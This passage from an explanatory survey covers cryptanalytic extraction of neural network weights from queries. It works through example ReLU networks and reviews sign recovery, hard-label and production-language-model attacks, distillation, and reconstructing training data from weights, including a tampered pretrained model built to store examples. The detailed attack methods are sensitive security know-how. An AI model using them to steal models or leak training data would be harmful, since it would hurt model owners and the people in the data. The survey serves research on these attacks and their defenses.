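Dividing 6 by 2 removes the unknown factor $c$ and shows that A's weight on $x_1$ is three times its weight on $x_2$ in magnitude, but not whether the two weights have the same sign. If they did, the slope change along the diagonal would be 6 + 2 = 8. The actual change is 6 − 2 = 4, so the weights have opposite signs. Up to scale, A's weights are (3, −1).

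A's weighted sum is zero at (1, 2), so $3\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 2 + b = 0$ and the bias is −1 on the same scale.

The same measurements at (4, 2) give slope changes of 1 and 2 along the axes and 3 along the diagonal. The diagonal change is the sum of the two axis changes, so B's weights have the same sign. They are (1, 2), and the bias is −8. Unit A is on throughout these measurements and adds a slope of 6 along $x_1$ on both sides of the point, so it doesn't affect the slope changes.

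The attacker needs the diagonal queries because of rounding errors. Without them, the attacker could step to one side of the critical point, measure the slope along every axis, and do the same on the other side. At (1.1, 2) the slopes are 6 and −2, and at (0.9, 2) both are 0, so the differences already have the right signs. But these measurements require a second step far smaller than the first, and rounding errors then swamp the result. Carlini and colleagues accept the extra diagonal queries because they allow steps that are orders of magnitude larger.

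For a unit with 784 inputs, the procedure makes two queries along each of 784 axes and 783 diagonals, plus one query at the critical point. That is about 3,100 queries per unit, not counting the search for critical points.

### Settling which side is on

The attacker still can't tell whether unit A computes $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$ or its negative, $-3x_1 + x_2 + 1$, because both are zero at the same inputs. The next layer can compensate for a wrong positive scale, but with the wrong sign the ReLU would be active on the half of the input space where it should output zero.

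Checking on which side of a critical point the output stays flat does not always show on which side the neuron is off. It works for A at (1, 2), but only because B is off there. At (3, 8), another critical point of A, B is on and the output is 11. Lowering $x_2$ to 7.9 switches A on, yet the output is still 11, because the rise in A exactly offsets the fall in B. Raising $x_2$ to 8.1 leaves A off and increases the output to 11.2, so the flat side is the one where A is on. Carlini and colleagues make this point on a slide in their talk on the attack: "local information is insufficient to recover neuron signs".

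The attacker can find the sign of A's weights and bias by moving in a direction that changes only A. B's weights are (1, 2) up to sign, so B stays constant if $x_1$ goes up by 0.2 while $x_2$ goes down by 0.1. From (3, 8), this step leads to (3.2, 7.9), where the network returns 12.4. The opposite step leads to (2.8, 8.1), where it returns 11, the same as at (3, 8). A is therefore on at (3.2, 7.9). The expression $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$ is positive there, so it has the right sign. If the output had changed at (2.8, 8.1) instead, the attacker would have flipped the signs of the weights and the bias.

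With more units, the attacker solves a set of linear equations to find a step that changes only one unit. Such a step generally exists if the layer has no more units than the network has inputs. The 784-128-1 digit network meets this condition, so its signs were easy to find. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search would have had to check $2^{128}$ combinations of signs.

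### Removing the first layer

Once the attacker has the hidden layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input without a query. The rest of the network is a linear function of those outputs, so the attacker only has to solve simultaneous equations to recover it.

Suppose the attacker has scaled each unit so that its first weight is 1. A is then $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}$, and B is $x_1 + 2x_2 - 8$. At (1, 2) both units output 0 and so does the network, so the last layer has no bias. At (2, 2), A outputs 1, B outputs 0 and the network returns 6, so A's output weight is 6. At (3, 8), A outputs 0, B outputs 11 and the network returns 11, so B's output weight is 1. The copy is

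$$6\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 8),$$

which is the original function with a factor of 3 moved from A's incoming weights to its outgoing one.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the attack up to this point wasn't new. Milli and colleagues had developed it for a service that returns gradients, and Jagielski and colleagues had made it work with ordinary queries. The 2020 paper by Carlini and colleagues added much higher precision and a way to continue into deeper layers.

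### What goes wrong in deeper layers

In a network with several hidden layers, the attacker recovers the first one, removes it, and treats the rest as a network with one fewer layer, though this is much harder in practice than it sounds.

The search along random lines finds critical points from all layers mixed together. The critical points of a first-layer unit form a flat surface that extends through the whole input space. (In the example, A's critical points are the straight line $3x_1 - x_2 = 1$.) A deeper unit receives its input through earlier units, so its surface bends wherever one of those switches on or off. Running the first-layer procedure at two critical points of the same first-layer unit gives the same weights both times, but at two critical points of the same deeper unit it usually gives different weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore kept the sets of weights that appeared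 more than once and discarded the rest, reasoning that a deeper unit was exceedingly unlikely to give consistent results by chance.

That assumption fails in deeper networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) showed that a deeper unit gives consistent results at two points if the same units are on in all the layers in between. Deep networks have many critical points in their later layers, so these false matches become common.

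The attacker also can't directly set the inputs to layers after the first. A second-layer unit's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which are never negative. At any given point about half of them are zero, so the attacker can't vary one while holding the others fixed. Instead, the attacker takes small steps from the critical point in random directions, uses the recovered first layer to compute how much each of the unit's inputs changed, and measures the change in slope with queries. Each direction gives one linear equation for the unit's weights, and enough directions determine the weights on the inputs that are nonzero at that point.

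Each critical point reveals only some of a unit's weights, because the attacker can't recover a weight whose input stays at zero around that point. The attacker therefore has to combine results from several points. Suppose a unit has five weights. One critical point gives (1, 2, ?, 3, ?) and another gives (?, 4, ?, 6, 3), each with its own unknown scale. In both, the fourth weight is 1.5 times the second, which suggests that the two points belong to the same unit. Doubling the first result and combining it with the second gives (2, 4, ?, 6, 3). If the ratios had differed, the attacker would have known that the points belonged to different units.

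To find the missing weight, the attacker follows the unit's critical surface to a region where the missing input is active. The attacker uses the recovered layers to calculate how far the surface extends before it bends, then moves to that bend and searches just beyond it for where the surface continues. This is repeated until the missing input becomes active. A random route would eventually reach such a region, but Carlini and colleagues use several orders of magnitude fewer queries by comparing 1,000 random directions at each stage and taking the one that brings the missing input closest to becoming active.

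Sometimes the equations have no unique solution. If only two first-layer units are on, small steps can change the later layers in at most two independent ways, even if three units are on in the second layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that this number never increases from one layer to the next. In a network with eight hidden layers of eight units each, Liu and colleagues found that the original method could solve for the weights at only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer.

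### The sign search and the growth of errors

Finding the signs takes much more computation in deeper layers. The attacker can still move one unit by itself if the network narrows quickly enough, which according to Canales-Martínez and colleagues means roughly halving in width at every layer. Most networks of practical interest don't narrow this quickly, so for them Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs.

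To test a combination of signs, the attacker collects critical points of a single unit in the next layer, choosing them so that each unit in the current layer is on at some points and off at others. That unit's weighted sum is zero at all of them. So if the guessed signs are right, one linear equation fits the current layer's outputs at every point, and if they are wrong, almost certainly none does. The attacker can reuse these points for every guess, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the width of the layer. But the computation doubles with each additional unit. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about $10^{77}$. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found a way to avoid this search, so it limits the 2020 method, not extraction in general.

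Errors also grow from layer to layer. A slope change is a small difference between nearly equal numbers, so most of their digits cancel in the subtraction. The first layer's weights come out with an error of about $10^{-6}$. The attacker then uses these weights to calculate the second layer's inputs, where the error grows to about $10^{-4}$, which can make the third layer unrecoverable.

To prevent this, Carlini and colleagues refine each layer before starting the next. They use the rough copy to predict where a unit's critical points should be, then search nearby in the real network for their actual positions. They can locate a point much more precisely than they can measure a slope. Since the unit's weighted sum is zero at every one of these points, the corrected positions give a new set of equations for its weights. Some searches find another unit's critical point, so the fit has to tolerate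 outliers. The refinement reduces the relative error in the weights about a millionfold, from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or better.

### The networks recovered in 2020

| Network | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 1 | 25,120 | $2^{19.2}$ (600,000) | $2^{-27.4}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 1 | 100,480 | $2^{21.5}$ (3 million) | $2^{-24.7}$ |
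| 10-10-10-1 | 2 | 210 | $2^{16.0}$ (66,000) | $2^{-38.0}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 2 | 420 | $2^{17.1}$ (140,000) | $2^{-38.7}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 2 | 4,020 | $2^{18.5}$ (370,000) | $2^{-40.4}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 1,110 | $2^{17.8}$ (230,000) | $2^{-23.4}$ |

The attack was less general than the headline figure of 100,480 parameters suggests, because all but 128 of them are weights in the first layer, which is easy to recover. The largest network with more than one hidden layer had 4,020 parameters, and no network had more than three hidden layers. But a training input would also be easiest to recognize in the first layer, since each of its units has one weight per pixel.

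The 100-fold reduction in queries over earlier work that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2020 holds only for the deeper networks. Rolnick and Körding, working at about the same time, needed 64 times as many queries as Carlini and colleagues for the 10-10-10-1 network and failed to recover the 10-20-20-1 network in ten attempts. On the 784-128-1 network, the earlier attack of Jagielski and colleagues used fewer queries, about 1.2 million, but its copy was wrong by as much as 34 on some inputs. The copy made by Carlini and colleagues was never wrong by more than about $4 \times 10^{-8}$.

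The worst-case errors are upper bounds. In most cases, the researchers calculated them by matching the copy's weights to the original's and working out how much the differences could change the output. An attacker doesn't have the original weights, so they could only compare the two models on a sample of inputs.

The 2020 paper's abstract describes its largest network as trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) say in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that all the 2020 tests used models trained on random data. Training on real images probably doesn't make a network harder to extract. Foerster and colleagues recovered a larger share of units correctly from networks trained on real images than from those trained on random data, and they have since extracted a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST.

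### The comparison with codebreaking

Carlini and colleagues argue that model extraction is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into encrypted text. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the codebreaker picks messages, sees how the cipher encrypts them, and tries to work out the key. In model extraction, the inputs correspond to the messages, the outputs to the encrypted texts, and the parameters to the key.

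A ReLU network is also structured like a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks. A typical block cipher runs several rounds, each combining a linear mixing step with small nonlinear functions called S-boxes. In a ReLU network, as Liu and colleagues explain, weighted sums are the linear step and ReLUs take the place of the S-boxes. The attack borrows from differential cryptanalysis, in which the codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and traces how the difference passes through the rounds. The inputs reached by steps of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ from a critical point form such a pair.

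The 2020 paper argues from this comparison that it would be very surprising if neural networks withstood chosen-plaintext attacks, since nobody designs them to and cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that do. This is a good reason to expect attacks to exist, but it is little guide to how much work they take. Jagielski and colleagues constructed artificial networks that resist extraction, and the deeper layers of even ordinary networks can be difficult to extract. In their talk, Carlini and colleagues answer "Yes" to the question of whether queries can reveal the parameters, with a footnote that excludes pathological networks, among other things.

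The paper also notes three limits to the comparison. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if they can merely distinguish its output from random noise, while model extraction has to recover actual parameters. A cipher's output contains all the information in the message, since the recipient must decrypt it, but a network may reduce 784 numbers to one. Finally, ciphers use exact arithmetic on a finite set of values, while networks use rounded real numbers, and the paper needs much of its method to control the rounding errors.

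The result matters for secure inference, a family of cryptographic protocols that let a customer use a model without revealing the input to its owner or seeing the parameters. The attack needs only the model's answers, which these protocols still reveal to the customer, so using such a protocol would not help a hospital protect its diagnostic model against extraction.

### What the attack assumes

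Carlini and colleagues assume a known architecture, arbitrary real-valued inputs, raw outputs and 64-bit arithmetic. They also assume that the network has a single output and uses only ReLU units. They consider only the restriction to ReLUs fundamental. Using one output is a convenience, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues found that additional outputs make their own sign recovery more reliable.

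The attack relies on the corner in the ReLU, so it would also work with other functions that have corners, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Smooth functions like the sigmoid have no critical points to find. Many current language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, so the 2020 attack doesn't apply to them directly. Smooth networks can still be extracted in other ways. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) recovers weights from networks with GELU, SiLU and sigmoid units. Its method uses the near-straight parts of these functions, which lie outside a narrow range. For some of these functions, the paper reports that recovering a unit's weights up to scale was easier than for ReLU.

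Keeping the architecture secret doesn't help much either. According to *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), researchers have worked out how to recover the layer sizes of a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The paper does the same for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, in which each unit takes input from a small patch. The recovered weights are zero outside the patch, so the pattern of zeros shows how the layer is built.

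The attack assumes access to logits, but confidence scores also work, because the softmax function is smooth and the abrupt changes in slope remain detectable. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails if the interface returns only the label, and they expect that adding noise to the computation would also defeat it. Some later attacks work with labels alone.

Limited precision is a more serious obstacle for the original attack. Suppose the attacker uses steps of one millionth and the service rounds its outputs to the nearest $2^{-31}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. Dividing by the step multiplies the rounding error by a million, so a measured slope change can be off by nearly 0.001. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, found that this much rounding completely breaks the original attack while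 changing the outputs by only about one part in $10^{10}$ on average. They still advise against relying on rounding as a defense. Low precision inside the model causes similar trouble. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), attacks of this type don't work on the paper's convolutional models, which compute in 16 bits, partly because the attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic.

The remaining assumption, that the attacker can submit any real-valued input, depends on the interface. A service that accepts lists of numbers may satisfy it, but one that accepts ordinary photographs does not, because each pixel has only 256 possible values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step is about 0.004, thousands of times larger than the steps in the rounding example, and other units may switch within that distance. The attacker also can't place an input exactly on a critical point. Many of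 the queries would need negative values or values far outside the normal range, which a service could reject.

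## How far parameter recovery has come, from small networks to deployed language models

Cryptanalysts have removed most of the limits of the 2020 attack. They no longer have to try every combination of signs, they can attack networks with well over three hidden layers, and they can work from labels alone. But the attacker must still be able to submit any input, and the target must compute with high precision. The deep networks recovered from queries alone are still tiny.

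### Finding the signs without a search

In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search over all combinations of signs with tests that need far less computation. In their main test, the neuron wiggle, the attacker starts at a critical point of one unit and shifts the input slightly in the direction that changes the unit's weighted sum fastest, then shifts it from the same point by the same distance in the opposite direction. The output usually changes more on the side where the unit is active, because the ReLU passes the change along there and blocks it on the other side.

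The two-unit network from the previous section shows why this works better than looking for the flat side:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 8).$$

At (3, 8), a critical point of unit A, the output is 11. A's weights are (3, −1), so the attacker steps from there by a tenth of that vector in each direction. The output rises by 2.1 to 13.1 at (3.3, 7.9) and falls by 0.1 to 10.9 at (2.7, 8.1). A is on at (3.3, 7.9), because the output changes more there.

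In a larger network the other units change too, and their combined effect is sometimes larger than the target unit's. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore pooled evidence from 200 critical points per unit to find its sign. For the first and last hidden layers, they instead solved systems of linear equations, which give all of a layer's signs at once.

They tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. They found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas the old search would have had to cover $2^{256}$ combinations in each layer. The experiment recovered only the signs, not all 1.2 million parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumed the attacker already knew every weight up to sign, and that the method for finding those weights didn't work in the deeper layers.

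### Eight layers from scores alone

Liu and colleagues presented the first complete attack on deep trained networks in *Navigating the Deep* (Eurocrypt 2026). They assumed the same access as in 2020, including raw outputs and 64-bit arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues put much of their work into rejecting false matches from deeper units. Such matches tend to form small groups, so the researchers discard small groups, along with any group that often matches points already traced to deeper layers. They also collect many more critical points at the start and reuse them to refine the weights, which avoids a slow new search for each layer.

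To recover the signs, they combined two of the 2023 methods. They used the neuron wiggle to determine the signs of the units with the clearest evidence, which left few enough unknowns to solve the linear equations for the rest. On the 256-unit CIFAR-10 network, again with the earlier weights supplied, the wiggle alone failed on 15 units when they capped the number of critical points, and the combination failed on none.

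The networks they attacked from start to finish were much narrower. One had 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight units, or about 25,000 parameters. Recovering it took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours on a desktop processor. The attack found 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output, but at least one missing weight did affect the output on about a quarter of inputs. On the rest, the copy's relative error was below 0.04%.

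These figures are compatible because the first layer of this network has 24,576 weights, while each later hidden layer has 64. Missing a few weights in the later layers barely changes the percentage but affects the output on many inputs. This method can't measure some of those weights. If an earlier unit is off at every critical point of a later one, the weight between them has no effect on the measurements, even though both units may be on together for other inputs.

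Doubling the width stopped the attack at the seventh layer. In a network with eight layers of 16 units, it recovered only 12 of that layer's units, at low precision. Liu and colleagues name rounding errors as the main remaining obstacle.

In all three networks, the attack recovered every first-layer weight that could affect the output. A training input would be easiest to recognize in that layer.

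### Following the decision boundary

When a service returns only labels, an attacker can't see most critical points, because a unit can switch on or off without changing the label. An earlier label-only attack recovered networks with at most four hidden units.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found a way around this in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), presented at Eurocrypt 2025. As long as no unit switches, the logits are linear functions of the input, so the boundary between two classes is flat. The boundary bends where it crosses a unit's critical surface, so an attacker who follows it can find critical points from labels alone.

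Suppose the two-unit network answers "yes" when its output is above 11 and "no" otherwise. For $x_2$ between 2.5 and 8, the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 3$. Above (3, 8), where A switches off, it turns onto the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 19$. Below (3, 2.5), where B switches off, it turns again. The attacker finds one point on the boundary by repeated halving, then follows it until the next point is off the straight line.

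The bend also gives information about the unit's weights. The boundary's perpendicular direction is (1, 0) on one side of (3, 8) and (1, 2) on the other. The two sides differ only in whether A contributes, so A's weights must be a mixture of the two directions. In this example, A's weights (3, −1) are 3.5 times the first direction minus half of the second. Labels don't reveal these proportions, but a second bend of the same unit gives another pair of directions. In a network with many inputs, the direction of the weights is the only one that can be mixed from both pairs. Bends from different units almost never share such a direction, so the same comparison also shows which bends belong to the same unit.

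To find the sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where the unit is on, because there its changes reach the later units. Since this doesn't always hold, the attacker takes a vote over 100 to 1,000 bends.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Most recovered weights were accurate to at least 18 binary digits, and all the signs were right. But they attacked each layer assuming the earlier ones were perfectly known, and they calculated the boundary's direction from the network's real weights instead of measuring it with queries. They also left out the time for sorting about a million bends by unit, which would have taken weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural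 Networks* (2026) has since made that sorting faster by several orders of magnitude.

### Units that almost never switch

Carlini and colleagues describe their attack as polynomial, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, because the attack needs bends from every unit and some units rarely switch.

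They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 units on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and fed them random inputs. In each layer they looked for the units that came closest to being always on or always off. The chance of seeing such a unit in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. If $p$ is the probability that a unit is on, the number of bends the attack found for that unit was proportional to $2p(1-p)$, the chance that two random inputs put it in different states. For a unit that is off for one input in a million, only about one pair of inputs in 500,000 does this.

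A copy can leave out units that are always off without harm, but not units that are always on, which Ito and colleagues call persistent. They showed that omitting even one persistent unit causes an error in the next layer's weights that levels off above zero as the attacker collects more bends.

Cross-layer extraction recovers the weights of a persistent unit, whose ReLU is always on and so passes its input through unchanged. Suppose such a unit outputs $2u + 3v + 1$, where $u$ and $v$ come from the previous layer, and the next layer multiplies this by 4. The next layer then receives $8u + 12v + 4$. The attacker can measure the 8 and the 12 at critical points of the next layer's units, and their ratio gives the persistent unit's weights up to scale. The copy has no ReLU at that position and works as long as the original unit stays on.

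When a layer has several persistent units, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights, which are enough to reproduce the outputs. In a test with 13 persistent units, the recovered mixtures matched the originals almost perfectly as a set. But if one of those units held a training input, the attacker would recover that input mixed with the weights of the other twelve.

An attack that skips units that are always off would also miss a data trap that has stored its input. To recover the trap, the attacker would have to find inputs that switch it on again.

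Ito and colleagues call both their own attack and that of Carlini and colleagues "entirely theoretical", because both assume the attacker can locate bends without numerical error.

### A complete attack using labels

Less than a year later, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same three researchers (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) extracted networks trained in the ordinary way from labels alone, with no access to the internal values. Carlini and colleagues had by then added a complete demonstration to their own paper, but they used a specially constructed network whose weights made the signs easy to find.

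Their main advance was a new test for signs that needs no queries beyond those already made to find the bends. The boundary's direction includes the unit's own weights only on the side where the unit is on. At (3, 8) in the two-unit network, the cosine of the angle between A's weights and the boundary's direction is 0.95 on the side where A is on and 0.14 on the side where it is off. (A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.) In a large network, the contrast at any one bend is much weaker, and the on-side value can be positive or negative. Ito and colleagues therefore compare how widely the values vary on each side, after correcting for how earlier layers distort the directions.

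The test used a network with five hidden layers of 128 units and supplied the exact weights up to sign. With 50 bends per unit, the method found 506 of 510 signs, compared with 337 for walking along the boundary.

The complete attack was on networks with 784 inputs, ten classes and hidden layers of 16 units:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
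| MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

Ito and colleagues recovered every unit except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. They measured agreement on 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, so the percentages don't directly measure how often the copies agree with the originals on pictures of digits or clothes.

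The attack needs too many queries to be practical against a paid service. At the $0.50 per thousand predictions that Google charged in 2016, the four-layer attacks would have cost about $2.6 million each and the six-layer attacks about $53 million. Almost all of the queries were used to collect bends.

### Networks of unknown design

Attacks on convolutional networks used to assume that the attacker knew the design of every layer. Liu, Ma and colleagues removed that assumption in September 2026.

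A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, to every patch of the image. The kernel is the same size as the patch where the recovered weights are nonzero. Other critical points show the same kernel in different places, and the smallest distance between two of these places is the step by which the kernel moves. If kernels are cut off at the edge of the image, the designer padded the image with zeros. The number of different kernels is the number of channels.

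The method recovers the same weights from either scores or labels, and it identified the design of every network tested. Fully extracting one network with two convolutional layers from its raw outputs took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. About 214,000 of those queries were enough to work out the design. The largest network in the main tests was a variant of LeNet-5, a digit reader from the 1990s, so these results are still far from modern image models.

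### One layer of a production language model

In 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* described an attack that recovers a single layer of a very large model. A language model's last step takes a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $\mathbf{s}$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{s}.$$

The vocabulary may have 50,000 or more tokens, while the hidden width $d$ is typically a few thousand, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden width of 2, and three prompts produce the logits (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (4, 5, 9). The third list is the second plus twice the first, and every further list would also be a weighted sum of the first two. The attacker concludes that the hidden width is 2.

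For a real model, the attacker sends more prompts than the largest plausible width and puts the resulting lists of logits into a matrix. The hidden width is the rank of this matrix, which is the largest number of lists of which none is a combination of the others. Rounding adds a little noise, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction.

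The same calculation gives the last layer itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W\mathbf{s} = (WG)(G^{-1}\mathbf{s}),$$

so no set of logits can distinguish $W$ from $WG$.

The commercial interfaces let customers raise chosen logits, so the attacker could push a few tokens at a time to the top, read their log-probabilities and subtract the amount added. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the full list of logits, up to a constant.

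The researchers recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they withheld at OpenAI's request, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

In response, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One defense the paper suggests is to stop customers from combining adjusted logits with returned log-probabilities. The paper also gives a slower attack that needs only the chosen token and the ability to adjust logits. An interface that returns only sampled text and doesn't let customers adjust logits blocks both attacks.

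The last layer isn't enough to run the model, because all the layers that produce the hidden state remain unknown. It is also the furthest from the input, so its weights don't correspond to the words of a prompt the way first-layer weights in an image network correspond to pixels. If a developer has finetuned a public model, its hidden width was already public.

### Copying the answers

Distillation doesn't require recovering parameters, because the copier only trains a new model on the original's answers. The new model can have a different design, and the copier doesn't need logits or high precision. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

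Ito and colleagues needed more than 4.8 billion queries to recover a network with 13,546 parameters. That is over 300 times the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026.

Image classifiers show the same contrast. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained copies of three CIFAR-10 classifiers with between 5 and 21 million parameters, using only labels and at most 45,000 queries per copy. They varied the copy's design, the query pictures and the number of queries, training 180 copies per target. They trained some copies entirely on pictures made by an image generator.

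The copies reproduced the targets' correct answers much better than their mistakes, so more accurate targets were easier to copy faithfully. This kind of copying takes little effort because the copy learns the same task as the target, which mostly means learning the right answers.

Distillation is a poor way to look for training inputs in a model's weights. The copy gets its weights from its own training, so its units needn't correspond to any in the original. If one unit of the original stored a patient's scan, a copy could give the same diagnoses without containing that scan. The original might still reveal training data in its answers, and a copier could collect it, but the data would then come from the text rather than from recovered parameters.

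### The gap in scale

The largest networks in this line of research are not the ones that anyone has extracted from queries alone:

| Attack | Parameters in the network | Output used | What the experiment left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | 1.2 million | Scores | Recovering the weights up to sign |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 935,370 | Labels | Sorting the bends, measuring boundary directions, errors from earlier layers |
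| Liu and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2026 | About 25,000 | Scores | Nothing, but the copy is complete on only 73% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 14,090 | Labels | Nothing, except units that are almost always off |

The digit network from 2020 has one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, more than either of the deep networks in the last two rows. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about seven million times as many as the network that Liu and colleagues extracted. No published attack has recovered all, or nearly all, of the parameters of a deployed language model from queries.

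More computing power alone wouldn't close this gap. A customer of a language model submits tokens, and no token lies a millionth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the attacker can't take the small steps these methods need. The model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the prompt, multiply numbers that depend on the input, so the function isn't made of flat pieces even if its units are ReLUs. Ordinary image classifiers are also out of reach for now. The larger ones that Oliynyk and colleagues copied have 21 million parameters, over 800 times as many as the network in the third row.

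All these attacks, however, start with no knowledge of the weights. Someone attacking a finetuned model may already know the pretrained parameters, and then needs to recover only what finetuning changed. An attacker who supplied the pretrained model can also choose in advance which few units will hold the data, and then needs to recover only those units.

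## How a corrupted pretrained model stores a training example

An attacker who has every weight of a finetuned model, whether extracted or published by the developer, doesn't have its training data, because an ordinary network's weights contain only the sums of many gradient steps. Researchers have worked out which examples went into those sums for small networks trained in particular ways. But a dishonest supplier can prepare a pretrained model so that some of its units each store a single example and then stop changing. The attacker then doesn't have to separate that example from others.

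### Recovering pictures from untampered weights

The attack in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* uses a theorem about where gradient training ends up. The theorem applies to two-class ReLU networks that have no shortcut connections and no biases beyond the first layer. If training continues long after such a network has classified every example correctly, its weights approach, up to scale, a solution of

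$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta;\mathbf{x}_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Here $\Phi(\theta;\mathbf{x}_i)$ is the network's output for the training example $\mathbf{x}_i$, the label $y_i$ is +1 or −1, and $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is how much the example contributes to the weights. It is zero except for the examples that the network classifies least confidently, so the attack can recover only those.

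The attacker knows $\theta$ but not the examples or the $\lambda$s. Haim and colleagues replace the examples with random noise, compute the right-hand side, and adjust the noise and the $\lambda$s until the result matches $\theta$. One of their networks has about 4.1 million parameters, each of which gives an equation, while its 500 training pictures contain only about 1.5 million pixel values.

This network classified CIFAR-10 photographs as animals or vehicles, and another classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognizable training pictures. But the conditions favoured the attack. The researchers trained for a million passes over the 500 pictures and started the first layer from unusually small weights. They also ran the search 100 times, which produced 100,000 candidate pictures, and found the best ones by comparing them with the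 real training set, which an attacker couldn't do.

Displaying each first-layer unit's weights as a picture worked much less well. At most three or four of the layer's 1,000 units looked like a training example.

A follow-up, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023), removed the need for small starting weights and attacked networks with more than two classes and up to 5,000 training images. It left convolutional networks and text to future work. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all attacks of this family still need small data sets, of a few thousand examples at most, and mostly simple fully connected networks. That size limit does not protect someone finetuning on a few hundred records, and *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that models trained on fewer examples are more vulnerable. It adds that the theory behind these attacks remains incomplete.

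How much a network leaks also depends on its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) adapted the attack to Adam and Muon, two alternatives to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In their main experiments, networks trained with Muon leaked the most, followed by SGD. Pictures recovered from networks trained with Adam were largely unrecognizable. For Adam, the corresponding equations depend only on which weights are largest in size and on their signs, which reveal little about the data. Habani and colleagues don't present this as a privacy guarantee. Whether Muon or SGD leaked more varied with the network and the amount of data.

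### Many training sets fit the same weights

Even with more equations than unknowns, a solution may not be the real training set. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many false training sets can satisfy the same equations.

Their proof merges and splits examples. Take a network with one hidden layer and two training examples, (1, 2) and (3, 0), that have the same label and switch on the same units. If both have $\lambda = 1$, they contribute a multiple of (1, 2) + (3, 0) = (4, 2) to the weights of each of those units. A single example at (2, 1) with $\lambda = 2$ lies between the other two, so it switches on the same units and makes the same contribution. The attacker could therefore find (2, 1), which was never in the training set. The attacker could also find two false examples on opposite sides of a real one instead of the real one itself.

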